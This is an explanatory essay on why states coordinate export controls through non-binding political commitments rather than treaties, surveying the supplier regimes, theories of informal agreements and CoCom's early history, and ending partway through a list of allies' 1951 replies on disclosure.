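# Why states use political commitments rather than treaties for export controls

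## The regimes and the two legal forms

Export controls are national rules that require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since 1950 the main exporting countries have coordinated these rules in supplier regimes, groups whose members agree on what to control and how to handle export requests. The controlled goods include uranium-enrichment equipment, chemicals for nerve agents, rocket engines and military sensors. None of the groups has a founding treaty. Their members' promises to each other are not binding under international law, so breaking one is not in itself illegal.

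The choice of political commitments is puzzling because governments did write treaties about the weapons themselves. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons bind their parties. Yet governments have almost always preferred political commitments for controlling trade in the means of making such weapons. The main exception is the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers conventional arms. Scholars have variously attributed the preference to the efficiency of informal rules, governments' wish to avoid their parliaments, and suppliers' wish to choose their own partners.

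### Licences, dual-use items and control lists

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular export. *Revising export control lists* (Evans 2014) divides a control system into lists, licensing and compliance. A company that wants to ship something sensitive applies for a licence. An official decides whether the product matches an entry on the list and, if it does, whether to allow the sale. Customs officers then check the shipment against the licence, and the state can fine or otherwise punish a firm that ships without one. Officials probably approve most applications, but the system still lets the state refuse a sale and gives it a record of who is buying what.

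Many of the items the regimes cover are dual-use, meaning goods, materials, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. A control list sets out the items that members have agreed should require an export licence. Listed items are not banned, and the entries describe technical features rather than brands. The MTCR, the regime for missiles, applies its tightest rules to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km. Less capable systems fall under lighter rules, which gives buyers a reason to order something just below the threshold. All the main regimes have therefore added "catch-all" controls, under which a government can require a licence for an unlisted item if it is likely to end up in a weapons programme.

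### Six groups

Five of the six groups below still operate. The sixth, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), was the Western countries' Cold War body and closed in 1994.

| Group | Founded | Subject | Members | Decision rule | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1950 | Arms, nuclear and industrial goods for communist states | 17 at its end in 1994 | Members jointly approved lists and individual exports | Political commitment, with unpublished lists |
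| Zangger Committee | 1971 | Nuclear material and equipment under Article III.2 of the NPT | 39 | Consensus | Political commitment that interprets a treaty |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | 1975 | Nuclear items and nuclear-related dual-use items | 48 | Consensus | Political commitment |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Items for chemical and biological weapons | 42 countries and the EU | Consensus | Political commitment |
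| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their components | 35 | Consensus | Political commitment |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use items | 42 | Consensus | Political commitment |

Sources differ on some of these figures. *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (Brockmann 2019) dates the NSG to 1974, and the group's membership page, *Participants*, gives 1974 as the year its founders joined. The group's longer account of itself, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated in May 2026, puts the first meetings in 1975. The Zangger count comes from a working paper by the Zangger Committee (2026). *Multilateral Export Control and Non-Proliferation Regimes*, an overview by the Pentagon's export-control office, DTSA, still lists 38 members. Counts of 43 for the Australia Group include the European Union.

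The memberships overlap heavily. Brockmann counted 30 states that belong to all four main regimes, which do not include CoCom or the Zangger Committee. But there are important gaps in membership. China belongs to the NSG and the Zangger Committee but not the MTCR, and India has joined the MTCR and the Australia Group but not the NSG.

Under the consensus rule, any member can block a decision, including one to admit a new member or change the lists. Under a second rule, national discretion, each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence. The NSG's members say in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) that the group takes no collective decisions on licence applications. Under CoCom, by contrast, Evans explains that if France wanted to sell a controlled computer to China, it needed the group's approval as well as its own licence.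 CoCom shows that a political commitment can be strict, though no later regime has had that power.

### What a treaty would add

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. It usually needs ratification, a state's formal consent to the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. If a party breaks a treaty, the other parties have a legal claim against it and may demand that it stop and make amends. A political commitment is a promise between governments that they intend to keep but that creates no obligation under international law. If a government breaks one, its partners can protest, stop sharing intelligence or retaliate in an unrelated dispute, but they have no legal claim. Brockmann calls the regimes "politically binding", which is the diplomats' phrase for this kind of commitment.

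Political scientists call bodies that run on such promises informal intergovernmental organizations. These are groups of three or more states that meet regularly on the basis of shared expectations, without a founding treaty or a formal secretariat. The MTCR fits this definition well, since France only handles its correspondence and hosts its meetings. Wassenaar fits less well because it has a small secretariat in Vienna.

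Legal form and strictness are separate matters. The MTCR's guidelines absolutely prohibit the export of factories for its most sensitive class of missiles, and they set a strong presumption against exporting the missiles themselves, whatever the buyer's purpose. Yet the regime states that its partners have taken on no legally binding obligations, and it has no means of verifying what they do. The NPT, by contrast, imposes a legal duty but never defines the equipment it covers. Article III.2 forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing it, to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. These safeguards let the agency check that nobody diverts the material to weapons.

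The Zangger Committee exists to supply the definition, and its members do this through political commitments. They agreed two memoranda in 1972 and accepted them by exchanging notes, each of which amounted to a unilateral declaration that the government would apply the memoranda through its own export law. Most members then sent identical letters to the head of the IAEA, who passed them on to all the agency's member states in 1974. The members did not sign a common legal text. A member that ignored the memoranda might still violate Article III.2, but the legal breach would be of the treaty, not the memoranda. The NSG also controls dual-use items, which Article III.2 does not mention.

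In 2004 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which also legally obliges every state to keep "appropriate controls" over materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution does not specify which pumps or precursor chemicals to stop, and states look to the regimes' lists for that. A good deal of law therefore covers these exports, but governments have kept the common list and the shared rules for using it out of international law.

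### How a list entry becomes law

The microbolometer array is the heat-sensing chip inside many thermal cameras. Firefighters use these cameras to find people in smoke, and soldiers use them to find people at night. According to Evans, entry 6.A.2.a.3.f of the 2014 Wassenaar dual-use list covered two-dimensional arrays of this kind whose elements respond to infrared light between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres, unless they were qualified for use in space.

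An entry like this begins as a proposal from one or more governments, with a written justification. At Wassenaar it goes to the Expert Group, where national specialists negotiate the wording in two formal sessions a year and an informal one between them. Engineers from industry can attend only as part of a government's delegation. The plenary, the yearly meeting of all the members, approves the text in December if no member objects. The new list then goes up on the Wassenaar website, but exporters have no new legal duty at this point. National implementation follows, as Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains.

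An exporter's legal duty arises when a lawmaker or ministry copies a regime's entry into binding rules. The European Union's dual-use list uses the Wassenaar wording almost unchanged. It refers to imaging cameras that contain microbolometer arrays with a specified range of wavelengths, rather than simply to "infrared cameras", so a manufacturer has to work out with the licensing authority whether its model fits the description. If it does, the firm needs a licence and faces punishment if it ships without one.

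Copies of the common list are not always exact. Members may add items at home, but by general understanding they do not remove any. Small differences still arise. Evans reports that the entry on drones, when translated into Russian, also covered model aircraft. Wassenaar's members agreed on a note to exempt them, but the note was never added to the EU list.

In the United States, a regime decision may also have to pass through several offices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the departments of Energy and Commerce all put the NSG's guidelines into effect, with Commerce handling dual-use items, according to the NRC leaflet *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. In *Implementation of Understandings Reached at the 2005, 2012, and 2013 Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2014), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security amended its regulations to include decisions up to nine years old. A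 later rule did the same for changes the NSG agreed in June 2019 and June 2022, according to the trade notice *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes*.

The legal form of the regime makes little difference to the camera maker, which faces binding national law either way. Most treaties would need the same kind of national legislation before they could bind a private firm. The form matters to the government because a treaty would give it a legal duty to the other parties to put the entry into law and keep it there. If the commitment is only political, the government can delay, reinterpret or drop the entry and risk only its partners' displeasure.

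### Five claimed advantages and two costs

Defenders of the political form make five claims for it.

1. It needs no ratification. A government can take part without a vote in parliament, so long as its existing export law lets it apply the rules.
2. It allows quick revision of the control list, because members can change an entry by a decision at a meeting and do not have to amend a treaty.
3. It protects confidentiality. CoCom never published its lists, and members of today's regimes still tell each other in private about refused licences and suspicious buyers.
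4. It keeps membership flexible. The NSG speaks of "factors taken into account" when it considers a candidate, which leaves its members room for judgement, and outsiders can follow a regime's guidelines without joining.
5. It offers deniability, a government's ability to deny that an arrangement exists, or that it owes anything under it.

All five claims compare two legal forms, so a regime's record alone cannot prove them. A regime may be quick or discreet because it is small or because its members trust each other, and a small treaty body might do just as well. The regimes' consensus rule also complicates the comparison. *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a chapter of an online course on non-proliferation, notes that consensus makes decisions harder to reach but makes members more likely to carry them out. Political commitments do not require consensus,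 and treaty bodies can adopt it too, so delay caused by a veto is weak evidence for or against either legal form.

Political commitments may also have two disadvantages. The first is that they may be less durable, meaning less likely to keep working after their members' interests diverge. Survival alone is a poor measure of durability. The NSG's guidelines stayed in place between 1978 and 1991, but the group says it was not active in those years. Better evidence is whether members still agree on changes to the list and write them into law, and whether they refuse exports in line with the guidelines even when doing so loses them a sale or offends an ally. The same standard applies to treaties, which can also remain in force while their parties ignore them.

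The second possible drawback is a lack of legitimacy, since states, including those outside the group, may not accept its rules as rightly made. Some outsiders do follow the rules, which is some evidence that they accept them. The Australia Group (2025) welcomed Albania as a state that follows its rules without being a member, and three states have made similar declarations to the MTCR. But a government may copy a list because Resolution 1540 obliges it to control something and a ready-made list saves it the work of writing one. Copying therefore shows that the list is useful, but not that the government accepts the right of a few dozen suppliers to write it. Better evidence comes from open forums such as the NPT review conferences, where outsiders have long complained of secrecy, exclusive membership and discrimination. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta,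 Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) reports continuing criticism of nuclear export controls from developing states. Even a sympathetic observer, Brockmann (2025), urged the Australia Group in its fortieth year to strengthen perceptions of its legitimacy.

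## The view that informality is the efficient design

One explanation of the regimes' form is that political commitments suited the job better than treaties would have. Treaties take time to conclude, attract publicity and limit freedom of action, and on this view governments accept these drawbacks only when they get something worthwhile in return. The argument comes from general work on international agreements. Most of that work covers export controls only in passing, so it is unclear how well the argument explains the supplier regimes.

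### Promises that put less at stake

Later writers mostly start from *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), an article by the political scientist Charles Lipson. Lipson argues that treaties get their force from reputation because international courts are weak. A company can sue when a deal falls through, as Pennzoil did in its fight with Texaco over Getty Oil, but a government with a legal claim against a treaty partner usually has no court that can make the partner comply. By long convention, a state that enters a treaty publicly stakes its reputation on keeping it. If it breaks the treaty, other governments will trust it less, and this risk makes its promise more believable.

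Governments do not always want to stake that much, because circumstances change and a government that breaks a public pledge faces consequences. Lipson thinks informal agreements are useful because their status is more ambiguous. They let governments avoid a formal, visible pledge, get around obstacles to ratification, settle matters quickly and quietly, and change or abandon the agreement later. They can also deal with major issues, as when the United States and the Soviet Union used one to settle the Cuban missile crisis.

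Lipson uses SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, to show how much an ambiguous promise lets a government do without breaking a clear commitment. The United States never ratified the treaty, but in 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut it if the Soviet Union did the same. President Reagan went on criticizing SALT II, endorsed the promise himself only in May 1982, and left it unclear which parts of the treaty the United States would observe. In June 1985 he repeated the promise, accused the Soviets of violations, and reserved the right to respond.

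Informality also has drawbacks. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, credit Lipson with pointing out that governments can abandon informal deals more easily, and that without a ratification debate they lose a chance to win public support and the public loses a chance to hold them to account.

Lipson's account fits the supplier regimes only in part. CoCom's unpublished lists match his picture of a quiet bargain. But today's regimes publish their guidelines and lists, so their promises are about as visible as a treaty's. How much each member owes under them remains ambiguous, because each government makes its own licensing decisions. For these regimes, the stronger part of Lipson's argument is that members can easily adjust or reinterpret their promises.

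### Why weaken your own promise?

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made the related argument in a 2000 article that soft law (a loose term for international rules that fall short of a fully binding treaty) lets states fit a commitment to their own circumstances and makes renegotiation easier. They expected states to choose softer arrangements when cheating would bring little gain and do little harm. In a companion article, they and three co-authors measured how legal an arrangement is on three scales: obligation (whether it binds), precision (how exactly it defines the conduct it requires) and delegation (whether a third party interprets or applies it). On this approach, even a binding treaty can be soft if it is vague.

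The supplier regimes score low on these scales for obligation and delegation, since nothing legally binds the members and no outside body rules on their conduct. But their lists are extremely precise. The missile regime's range and payload thresholds and Wassenaar's wavelengths for thermal cameras are more exact than most treaty language. General theories tend to assume that informal arrangements are vague as well as non-binding. To account for export controls, they have to explain why governments would negotiate such detailed text and then leave it without legal force.

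In *The Design of International Agreements* (2003), the law professor Andrew Guzman names three ways states can make their promises more believable: a binding treaty, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring. Because states already struggle to make their promises believable, one would expect them to use all three, and Guzman found it puzzling that many agreements include none.

Guzman rejects the usual explanation for soft law, which is flexibility. A government benefits from its own freedom to back out but suffers from its partner's. If the partner backs out whenever that suits it, the agreement is worth less to both sides. States that want flexibility can also write it into a treaty, through an escape clause, a short notice period for withdrawal or an easy amendment procedure. Guzman accepts that domestic politics explains part of the preference for soft law, but he looks for a reason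 that would apply even without it.

His own explanation is based on what happens after a breach. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation, but unlike the damages a company pays for breaking a contract, that loss is not transferred to anyone. If Russia broke an arms agreement with the United States, governments everywhere would trust Russia less, but the United States would recover almost nothing. A stronger legal form makes compliance more likely but also makes each breach more wasteful. Two governments seeking the largest joint gain may therefore prefer a weaker form if they think a breach is likely whatever they sign.

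A hypothetical example shows the trade-off. Suppose an agreement is worth 6 to two states together if they keep it and nothing if one of them breaks it. The violator loses 5 in reputation if the agreement is a treaty and 1 if it is a political commitment. If the treaty form raises the chance of compliance from 70% to 90%, the treaty is worth 4.9 on average and the political commitment 3.9, so the treaty is better. But if the states are under such pressure that the treaty form raises the chance only from 45% to 50%, the treaty is worth 0.5 and the political commitment 2.15.

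Guzman gives a coherent reason for weak promises, but he assumes part of what he sets out to explain. He supposes that states choose whatever form maximizes their joint gains, and infers that the weak forms they choose must benefit them. His explanation is also awkward for supporters of the supplier regimes, since it would mean that members avoided a treaty partly because they expected some among them to break the rules.

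Guzman credits another law professor, Kal Raustiala, with a more favorable explanation, which is that states can trade the form of an agreement against its substance. A government that would sign only a weak treaty might accept a strict rule if it was not legally binding. The missile regime's flat ban on exporting production facilities for its most sensitive systems is at least consistent with this, but it cannot confirm the trade because it does not show what the same governments would have accepted in a treaty.

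### Three criteria, applied to the regimes

Lipson and Guzman write about single agreements, but a supplier regime is a standing group that meets year after year. In *Cooperation under Autonomy*, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) built a dataset of such informal intergovernmental organizations. To be included, a group must be a high-level association of at least three states, have explicitly shared expectations but no founding treaty, and meet repeatedly without a secretariat.

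The codebook defines these criteria more exactly. "High-level" means that the people attending at least some of the meetings, such as ministers or ambassadors, can make political commitments for their governments, which excludes purely technical networks. The main sign of a founding treaty is an entry in the UN Treaty Series. A group fails the secretariat test if it has a named secretariat with a permanent address or hires its own permanent staff, but not if a member government or another organization only lends it administrative help.

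Vabulas and Snidal use the MTCR to illustrate the whole definition. It is a good example because it is plainly an organization, with members, meetings and rules, but lacks the charter and headquarters people usually expect.

The Australia Group also qualifies. Vabulas and Snidal cite it as a group that manages without a secretariat, since Australia and France host its plenaries, and they cite the Zangger Committee as a long-lived one. In their 2011 draft, they used the Nuclear Suppliers Group as an example of regular meetings, because it holds a yearly plenary and further sessions of its consultative and information-exchange bodies. The high-level test is the hardest for all these groups to meet, since much of their work is technical. Wassenaar's Expert Group would fail it on its own. The plenaries probably pass, because delegates there can commit their governments.

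Wassenaar as a whole falls outside the definition because it has a secretariat. CoCom is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether the staff behind its export rulings amounted to a secretariat. The criteria also exclude how much power a group has over its members, so the classification would not reflect CoCom's veto over individual sales.

### When governments choose the informal form

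In the 2011 draft, Vabulas and Snidal list four general advantages of informal organizations: members give up less autonomy, keep more flexibility, control who gets information, and spend less on negotiation. Formal organizations are better at running large operations and at monitoring and punishing members that cheat, so states should choose between the two according to what they need.

States sometimes want both formal and informal institutions. An informal group can complement a formal organization when governments are unsure of each other's preferences and need somewhere to agree on a common position first. The Zangger Committee's work on interpreting the NPT fits this description fairly well.

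At other times an informal group replaces a formal one. Vabulas and Snidal expect this when governments need speed, flexibility or ambiguity, or when they can do without strong enforcement. They suggest that enforcement matters less when members have little incentive to cheat, when cheating does little harm to others, or when members find the subject too sensitive to accept outside scrutiny.

Export controls do not fit the first two situations. A supplier that refuses a sale gives up money, so it has a real temptation to sell. If a rival supplier makes the sale instead, the refusal has achieved nothing and every member faces the resulting weapons programme. The remaining explanation is sensitivity, which may well be right, since licensing decisions involve intelligence, alliances and domestic industry. *Cooperation under Autonomy* also leans this way, arguing that states are especially protective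 of their sovereignty and secrets in security matters. But if governments accepted weak enforcement because they disliked scrutiny, the political form was a compromise they could tolerate, and not necessarily the design that would control exports best.

### What the counts show

States have created many more informal organizations in recent decades. Vabulas and Snidal found 149 that had existed at some point since 1815. Only three date from the nineteenth century, and numbers began to rise steeply in the 1980s, whereas formal organizations multiplied after the Second World War and levelled off in the 1990s. Security is the main concern of 32% of the informal groups but only 4% of the formal ones, so the supplier regimes work in a field where informality is common.

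These figures depend heavily on definitions. The 2011 draft listed only about 30 examples, even though its looser definition allowed groups of two states and expectations that members had never put into words. The jump to 149 therefore reflects a much wider search rather than growth over nine years. The later dataset also lists well over 200 "close calls" that it excludes. Informal groups leave few records, so older and more obscure ones are easy to miss, which may exaggerate the recent rise.

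The secretariat criterion also makes a large difference. By 2017, 94 of the 149 groups still met all three criteria, 19 had ended without a replacement, and the other 36 had become more formal. Of these 36, 21 had added a permanent secretariat, 4 had adopted a treaty and 11 had done both. The 21 that added only a secretariat still had no treaty, so counting by legal form alone gives 115 surviving groups without a treaty instead of 94. Only 15 of the original 149, or about 10%, ever adopted one.

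Fewer informal groups adopted a treaty than would be expected if informality were just a stage on the way to one. This is the best evidence in the dataset for the efficient-design view. The purely informal groups still operating in 2017 were 19 years old on average. Only 13% of all the informal groups had stopped operating, compared with 34% of formal organizations in a separate count by the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni. Vabulas and Snidal warn that the informal groups are younger and have had less time to fail.

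Their test for death is also blunt, because it treats any group as dead after ten years without activity. A researcher applying it in 1990 would have declared the NSG dead shortly before it revived. The counts show that governments are content to keep informal organizations going, but not whether members keep their promises.

### If cheating is free, why agree?

The political scientist Daniel Verdier thinks the efficiency argument undermines itself. Part of the effort of negotiating and ratifying a treaty goes into making its promises credible. A government that has consulted its ministries and won a vote in parliament has shown that it means to comply. If an informal agreement saves this effort by letting members cheat, there seems to be no reason to have the agreement. Verdier calls this the dilemma of informal governance in *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*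 (2015).

His model has two countries, i and j, facing a series of situations in which one should get its way and the other should give way. In export controls, one supplier might ask the other to refuse a sale that threatens the first. The country that gets its way gains f, and the country that gives way loses b_i or b_j. If both insist, neither gains anything.

The agreement settles in advance whose turn it is, but only for some situations. The share that it covers clearly is α, which measures its precision. Of the clear situations, a share β goes to country i and the rest to country j. In the unclear ones both countries insist and get nothing. When it is i's turn, the two together receive f − b_j, and when it is j's turn they receive f − b_i. Averaging over all situations gives their joint payoff for one round:

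α(f − (1 − β)b_i − βb_j)

Suppose a country gains 10 when it gets its way and loses 4 when it gives way, and the two countries take equal turns, so that β = 0.5. Their joint payoff is then α(10 − 2 − 2), or 6α. A perfectly precise agreement is worth 6 a round, one that covers half the situations is worth 3, and one that covers none is worth 0.

The formula assumes that both countries keep the bargain. The temptation to break it appears when the payoffs are split between them. With a perfectly precise agreement and the same numbers, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

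| | Country j keeps the bargain | Country j always insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Country i keeps the bargain** | 3 each | i gets −2, j gets 5 |
| **Country i always insists** | i gets 5, j gets −2 | 0 each |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by insisting, whatever the other does, but both get nothing if both insist. In Verdier's model, a treaty addresses this by having both countries stop cooperating for one round after a breach and then start again. This deters cheating only if the cheating country loses more from the missed round than it saved by the breach. With a cost of 4, the punishment is too weak because the missed round is worth only 3 to that country. With a cost of 2, the missed round is worth 4, and the punishment is enough if the countries care enough about the future.

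An informal agreement in the model has no such punishment, so the only countries that cooperate are those that gain from giving way, which Verdier calls "harmony types". One example is a supplier that would refuse the sale anyway for its own safety. Other writers often say that informal groups work because their members are like-minded. Verdier replies that fully like-minded states hardly need an agreement, and that a government cannot easily tell which partners are like-minded. Ratification costs would help to screen out insincere partners, but an informal agreement has none.

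Verdier also doubts that uncertainty favours informality. An imprecise treaty performs badly in his simulations because the two countries keep punishing each other over situations the treaty never settled. Dropping the punishment helps, but only if both would cooperate without it. A treaty that sends unclear cases to a third party can do better still when many cases are unclear, although he admits that the ranking depends on the values he chooses for the simulations.

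The supplier regimes specify precisely which items need a licence, but they are often much vaguer about whether to refuse a particular buyer, because national discretion leaves that decision to each member. This leaves scope for cheating, since a member can copy every entry on the control lists into its law and still approve a sale that its partners think dangerous.

### Can suppliers switch partners?

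Verdier's answer to the dilemma is that countries in an informal arrangement can leave a bad partner and find another. He compares them to an unmarried couple, each of whom can walk out. A partner that cheats a country known to cooperate reliably will lose it and have to take its chances with a stranger. If the partner gives up only a little by cooperating, keeping the reliable country is worth more than the gain from cheating. Verdier concludes that informal cooperation can last between a known reliable cooperator (a "harmony type") and a country with a mild temptation to cheat, provided that other partners are available, but not when the temptation is strong.

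The view that informality is efficient fits some kinds of security cooperation well. For example, a government that wants help stopping suspicious ships can work with whichever others are willing. The view fits export controls less well. If one of the few countries that make a key component starts selling it freely, the other suppliers can exclude that country from their meetings and stop sharing intelligence with it, but the component is still for sale. They cannot solve this by finding a better-behaved partner, because they need that particular country's restraint.

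Exclusion may still deter a government that values the information or standing that membership brings. The threat is probably weaker under the consensus rule, because the offender can object to any formal decision against it. And when a large contract is at stake, the temptation to break the commitment may not be mild.

### CoCom and the polarization test

Verdier tests his model on two centuries of security agreements. Great powers have more possible partners when the world is not divided into fixed camps, so he expects informal arrangements in fluid periods and treaties in polarized ones. He includes export control among the subjects this applies to. The history broadly fits his prediction. After 1815 the European powers managed crises through loose conferences, and before 1914 they formed rigid alliances by treaty. By the mid-1950s about 50 countries had signed formal defence agreements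 with one of the two Cold War superpowers. Informal coalitions spread after the Soviet bloc collapsed.

CoCom does not fit Verdier's account. Governments set it up in 1950, when the two camps were hardening and, in his view, nobody had an outside option, so his account predicts a treaty. Verdier does not explain why CoCom was informal. He mentions it in a single sentence, which wrongly calls it the only informal export-control regime of the Cold War. On the next page he dates the Nuclear Suppliers Group to 1974, and the Zangger Committee is older. The Australia Group and the MTCR also began before the Cold War ended. Of the six supplier regimes, only Wassenaar clearly belongs to the period after the Cold War.

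He writes that after the Cold War, attention moved from alliances and arms control, which suited treaties, to export control and terrorism, which seemed better suited to informal handling. If export controls suit informality in any period, the subject matter explains why states choose informal commitments, and polarization adds little to the explanation.

The model could explain CoCom in two ways, neither of which Verdier takes up. Its members might have been harmony types, all afraid of the same enemy, but then they would hardly have needed the power to veto one another's exports. Or one member might have been able to do without the others while they could not do without it, which in the model gives that member a powerful threat. Verdier rules this out when he says that bipolarity reduced outside options for everyone, including the superpowers.

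A third possibility, which goes beyond his argument, is that the informal CoCom drew credibility from the formal NATO alliance, much as the Zangger Committee gets its legal duty from the NPT. Most of CoCom's members also belonged to NATO, and by ratifying the North Atlantic Treaty they had already accepted the kind of burden that shows a government is serious. If CoCom did rely on NATO in this way, it is weaker evidence that political commitments can work without a treaty.

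## The view that governments were avoiding parliaments and domestic law

Another explanation is that governments choose political commitments because they are easier to get past opponents at home, whether or not they are the best way to control exports. Ratification gives opponents in parliament a chance to delay a treaty or vote it down. Courts may later apply the treaty, and voters find out what their government has promised. A political commitment lets ministers and officials avoid most of this.

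### Roger's theory of domestic politics

The political scientist Charles Roger (2016) gives a general version of the argument in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*. He criticizes efficiency theories for leaving out domestic politics and power, and begins by asking which officials negotiate. Some work for political institutions such as the US State Department, whose heads answer to elected politicians. Others work for independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which politicians cannot easily direct.

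Roger expects politicians to prefer treaties, because signing one looks like leadership and makes it harder for their successors to change course, and independent regulators to prefer informal arrangements, because ratification would bring legislators and lawyers into their work. But politicians may settle for an informal body if too many people at home could block a treaty, and regulators may have to accept a treaty if politicians take over the delegation.

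Governments then bargain with each other over the form of the agreement. A government that is content with the status quo has an advantage, since it loses little if the talks fail. A stronger government can overcome this advantage by offering payments or threatening sanctions.

Roger's main example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In the 1940s governments were negotiating an International Trade Organization, but American interest groups opposed it and the make-up of Congress changed. US policymakers built up the GATT instead, and the Europeans had to accept this. The case shows policymakers avoiding Congress, but it is a poor example of choosing a political commitment because the GATT was itself a binding agreement.

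Roger also tested the theory on 90 organizations that 25 OECD countries created between 1950 and 2005. He scored each delegate +1 if they came from an independent agency and −1 if they did not, then weighted each country's average by its GDP. For example, if a country with 80% of the group's GDP sends three regulators and one diplomat, its delegation averages 0.5. If a country with the other 20% sends only diplomats, its delegation averages −1. The group then scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, a slight lean toward the regulators.

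Roger found that the nature of the problem had some effect on the form, but domestic constraints and the independence of negotiators in powerful states mattered a great deal. These are correlations, and regulators may tend to lead on technical subjects that suit informal cooperation anyway, though Roger tries to correct for such problems. His sample also leaves out any body with members beyond the 25 countries, so it provides little evidence about a group like today's NSG, which includes China.

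Diplomats and officials from economic ministries ran the talks that created CoCom, and Roger would expect people like them to want a treaty. His theory can explain CoCom only if they also expected serious opposition at home.

### How CoCom began

The United States decided in December 1947 to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc and soon wanted its allies to do the same. The Commerce Department's *The Consultative Group* (1955), a secret draft history, explains that the 1948 law behind the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for European recovery, already required limited parallel action. From August 1948, American aid officials raised the matter with each European government separately. They had two lists, 1A for goods to embargo and 1B for goods to limit in quantity.

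Several European governments met in Paris on 17 January 1949 to discuss the 1A list. Siegbert (1949), the deputy head of the American aid mission in London, cabled an account based on what the British had told him. France had called the meeting at Britain's suggestion, and Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland attended. The hosts did not invite the Anglo-American zone of occupied Germany, partly because they thought the others would speak less freely in front of an American.

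Most of the governments wanted to handle the controls discreetly so that the Soviet bloc would not see them as a declaration of economic warfare. France was willing to agree on its own list in consultation with Washington. Some governments would accept the American list only as information, and others avoided any firm commitment. The Italian delegate talked only about Italy's recent trade agreement with the Soviet Union. The talks were less secret than the participants hoped, since Polish trade negotiators already knew about the British list.

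In October 1949 American officials joined informal meetings in Paris, which produced the Consultative Group, a body for ministers or their representatives. In November the members decided to make the group permanent. In January 1950 they agreed to set up CoCom as a working committee under it. The Commerce Department dates CoCom's first meeting to February 1950.

*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter on CoCom by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, dates the start of CoCom's operations to 1 January 1950. OTA says the three leading powers agreed on a general direction before holding "careful, delicate—and secret" discussions with other European governments. Several of those governments doubted that the embargo was legal, and many had policies of neutrality that membership seemed to threaten.

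OTA does not say which laws were at issue. Existing trade agreements were probably one source of the doubts. In 1951 Belgium wanted any public statement on CoCom to explain that members had agreed exceptions to the embargo so they could honour existing obligations.

Sweden and Switzerland attended the first Paris meeting but never joined CoCom, although both could supply some of the goods on its lists. OTA describes their cooperation as informal and somewhat unpredictable. They avoided sales that would cause a serious confrontation with the members, but they had little interest in formalizing the relationship.

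### Neither treaty nor executive agreement

OTA found that CoCom rested on neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that its members were not legally obliged to take part or to follow its decisions. It doubted that the founding promise had ever been put in writing, and thought the members had most likely made a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow licensing rules that they adopted unanimously. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, from the early 1980s, uses almost the same phrase and adds that CoCom had no standing under international law. CoCom did put its working rules in writing, and the Consultative Group approved its lists and basic principles in May 1950.

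The simplest version of the avoidance argument has trouble explaining why the United States did not use an executive agreement. In American practice, the president can conclude this kind of international agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, and it can still bind the United States under international law. If American officials had only wanted to avoid a Senate vote, they could have tried an executive agreement.

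Governments may have avoided even binding agreements that needed no parliamentary vote because these would have been hard to keep secret. The United Nations Charter requires members to register their international agreements, including executive agreements, and the UN then publishes them.

Parliaments in those years probably would not have rejected every security treaty. In 1949 the United States and most of CoCom's European members ratified the North Atlantic Treaty, which carried much heavier obligations. But a defence pact promised them protection, whereas an embargo would deprive some of them of markets and supplies, since Western Europe still bought grain, coal and timber from the East.

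### What officials said about parliaments and voters

In the telegrams from 1949 and 1951, officials worry about exposure at home but do not mention ratification. Siegbert reported that the British government thought it would have to issue its new controls as a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation, and that this would "undoubtedly raise questions in Parliament". The Foreign Office insisted that the published order should contain no hint of discrimination. British officials therefore planned to require licences for every destination and then promise open licences for the Commonwealth, the Western Hemisphere and Western Europe, so that the order would look neutral but in practice single out the Soviet bloc.

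Britain had to face Parliament even without a treaty, because it needed domestic rules to bind its exporters. Later measures also needed domestic rules. In 1955 the Commerce Department expected several members to control their nationals' dealings in goods held abroad once they had met "legislative or other legal requirements".

An exchange in the House of Commons shows how little MPs knew at the time. Ten days after the first Paris meeting, an MP asked which exports had been vetoed by the committee that supervised exports to Eastern Europe. Harold Wilson, the minister for trade, replied that the MP was mistaken to think there was such a committee (Hansard, 1949). Wilson may have been telling the truth, since CoCom did not yet exist and the MP may have meant a committee inside the British government.

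The best evidence of domestic fears comes from May 1951, when the Senate unanimously approved an amendment to cut off economic aid to countries that sold war materials to the Soviet bloc. Secretary of State Dean Acheson (1951) blamed the vote largely on secrecy, which had kept the government from showing Congress how far its allies were cooperating. He asked the allies to let the United States disclose CoCom's existence and membership and publish a detailed description of the main embargo list.

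The State Department (1951) summarized their replies two days later:

- France strongly objected because publication might affect its elections and talks among the four main powers.
- Italy also feared for its elections, but reluctantly accepted whatever publicity was absolutely essential.
- Britain agreed if the others did and if the list of goods under quantity limits stayed secret.
- West Germany, Canada and Denmark agreed if the other members did.
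- The Netherlands and Belgium agreed but wanted the statement to explain their position.
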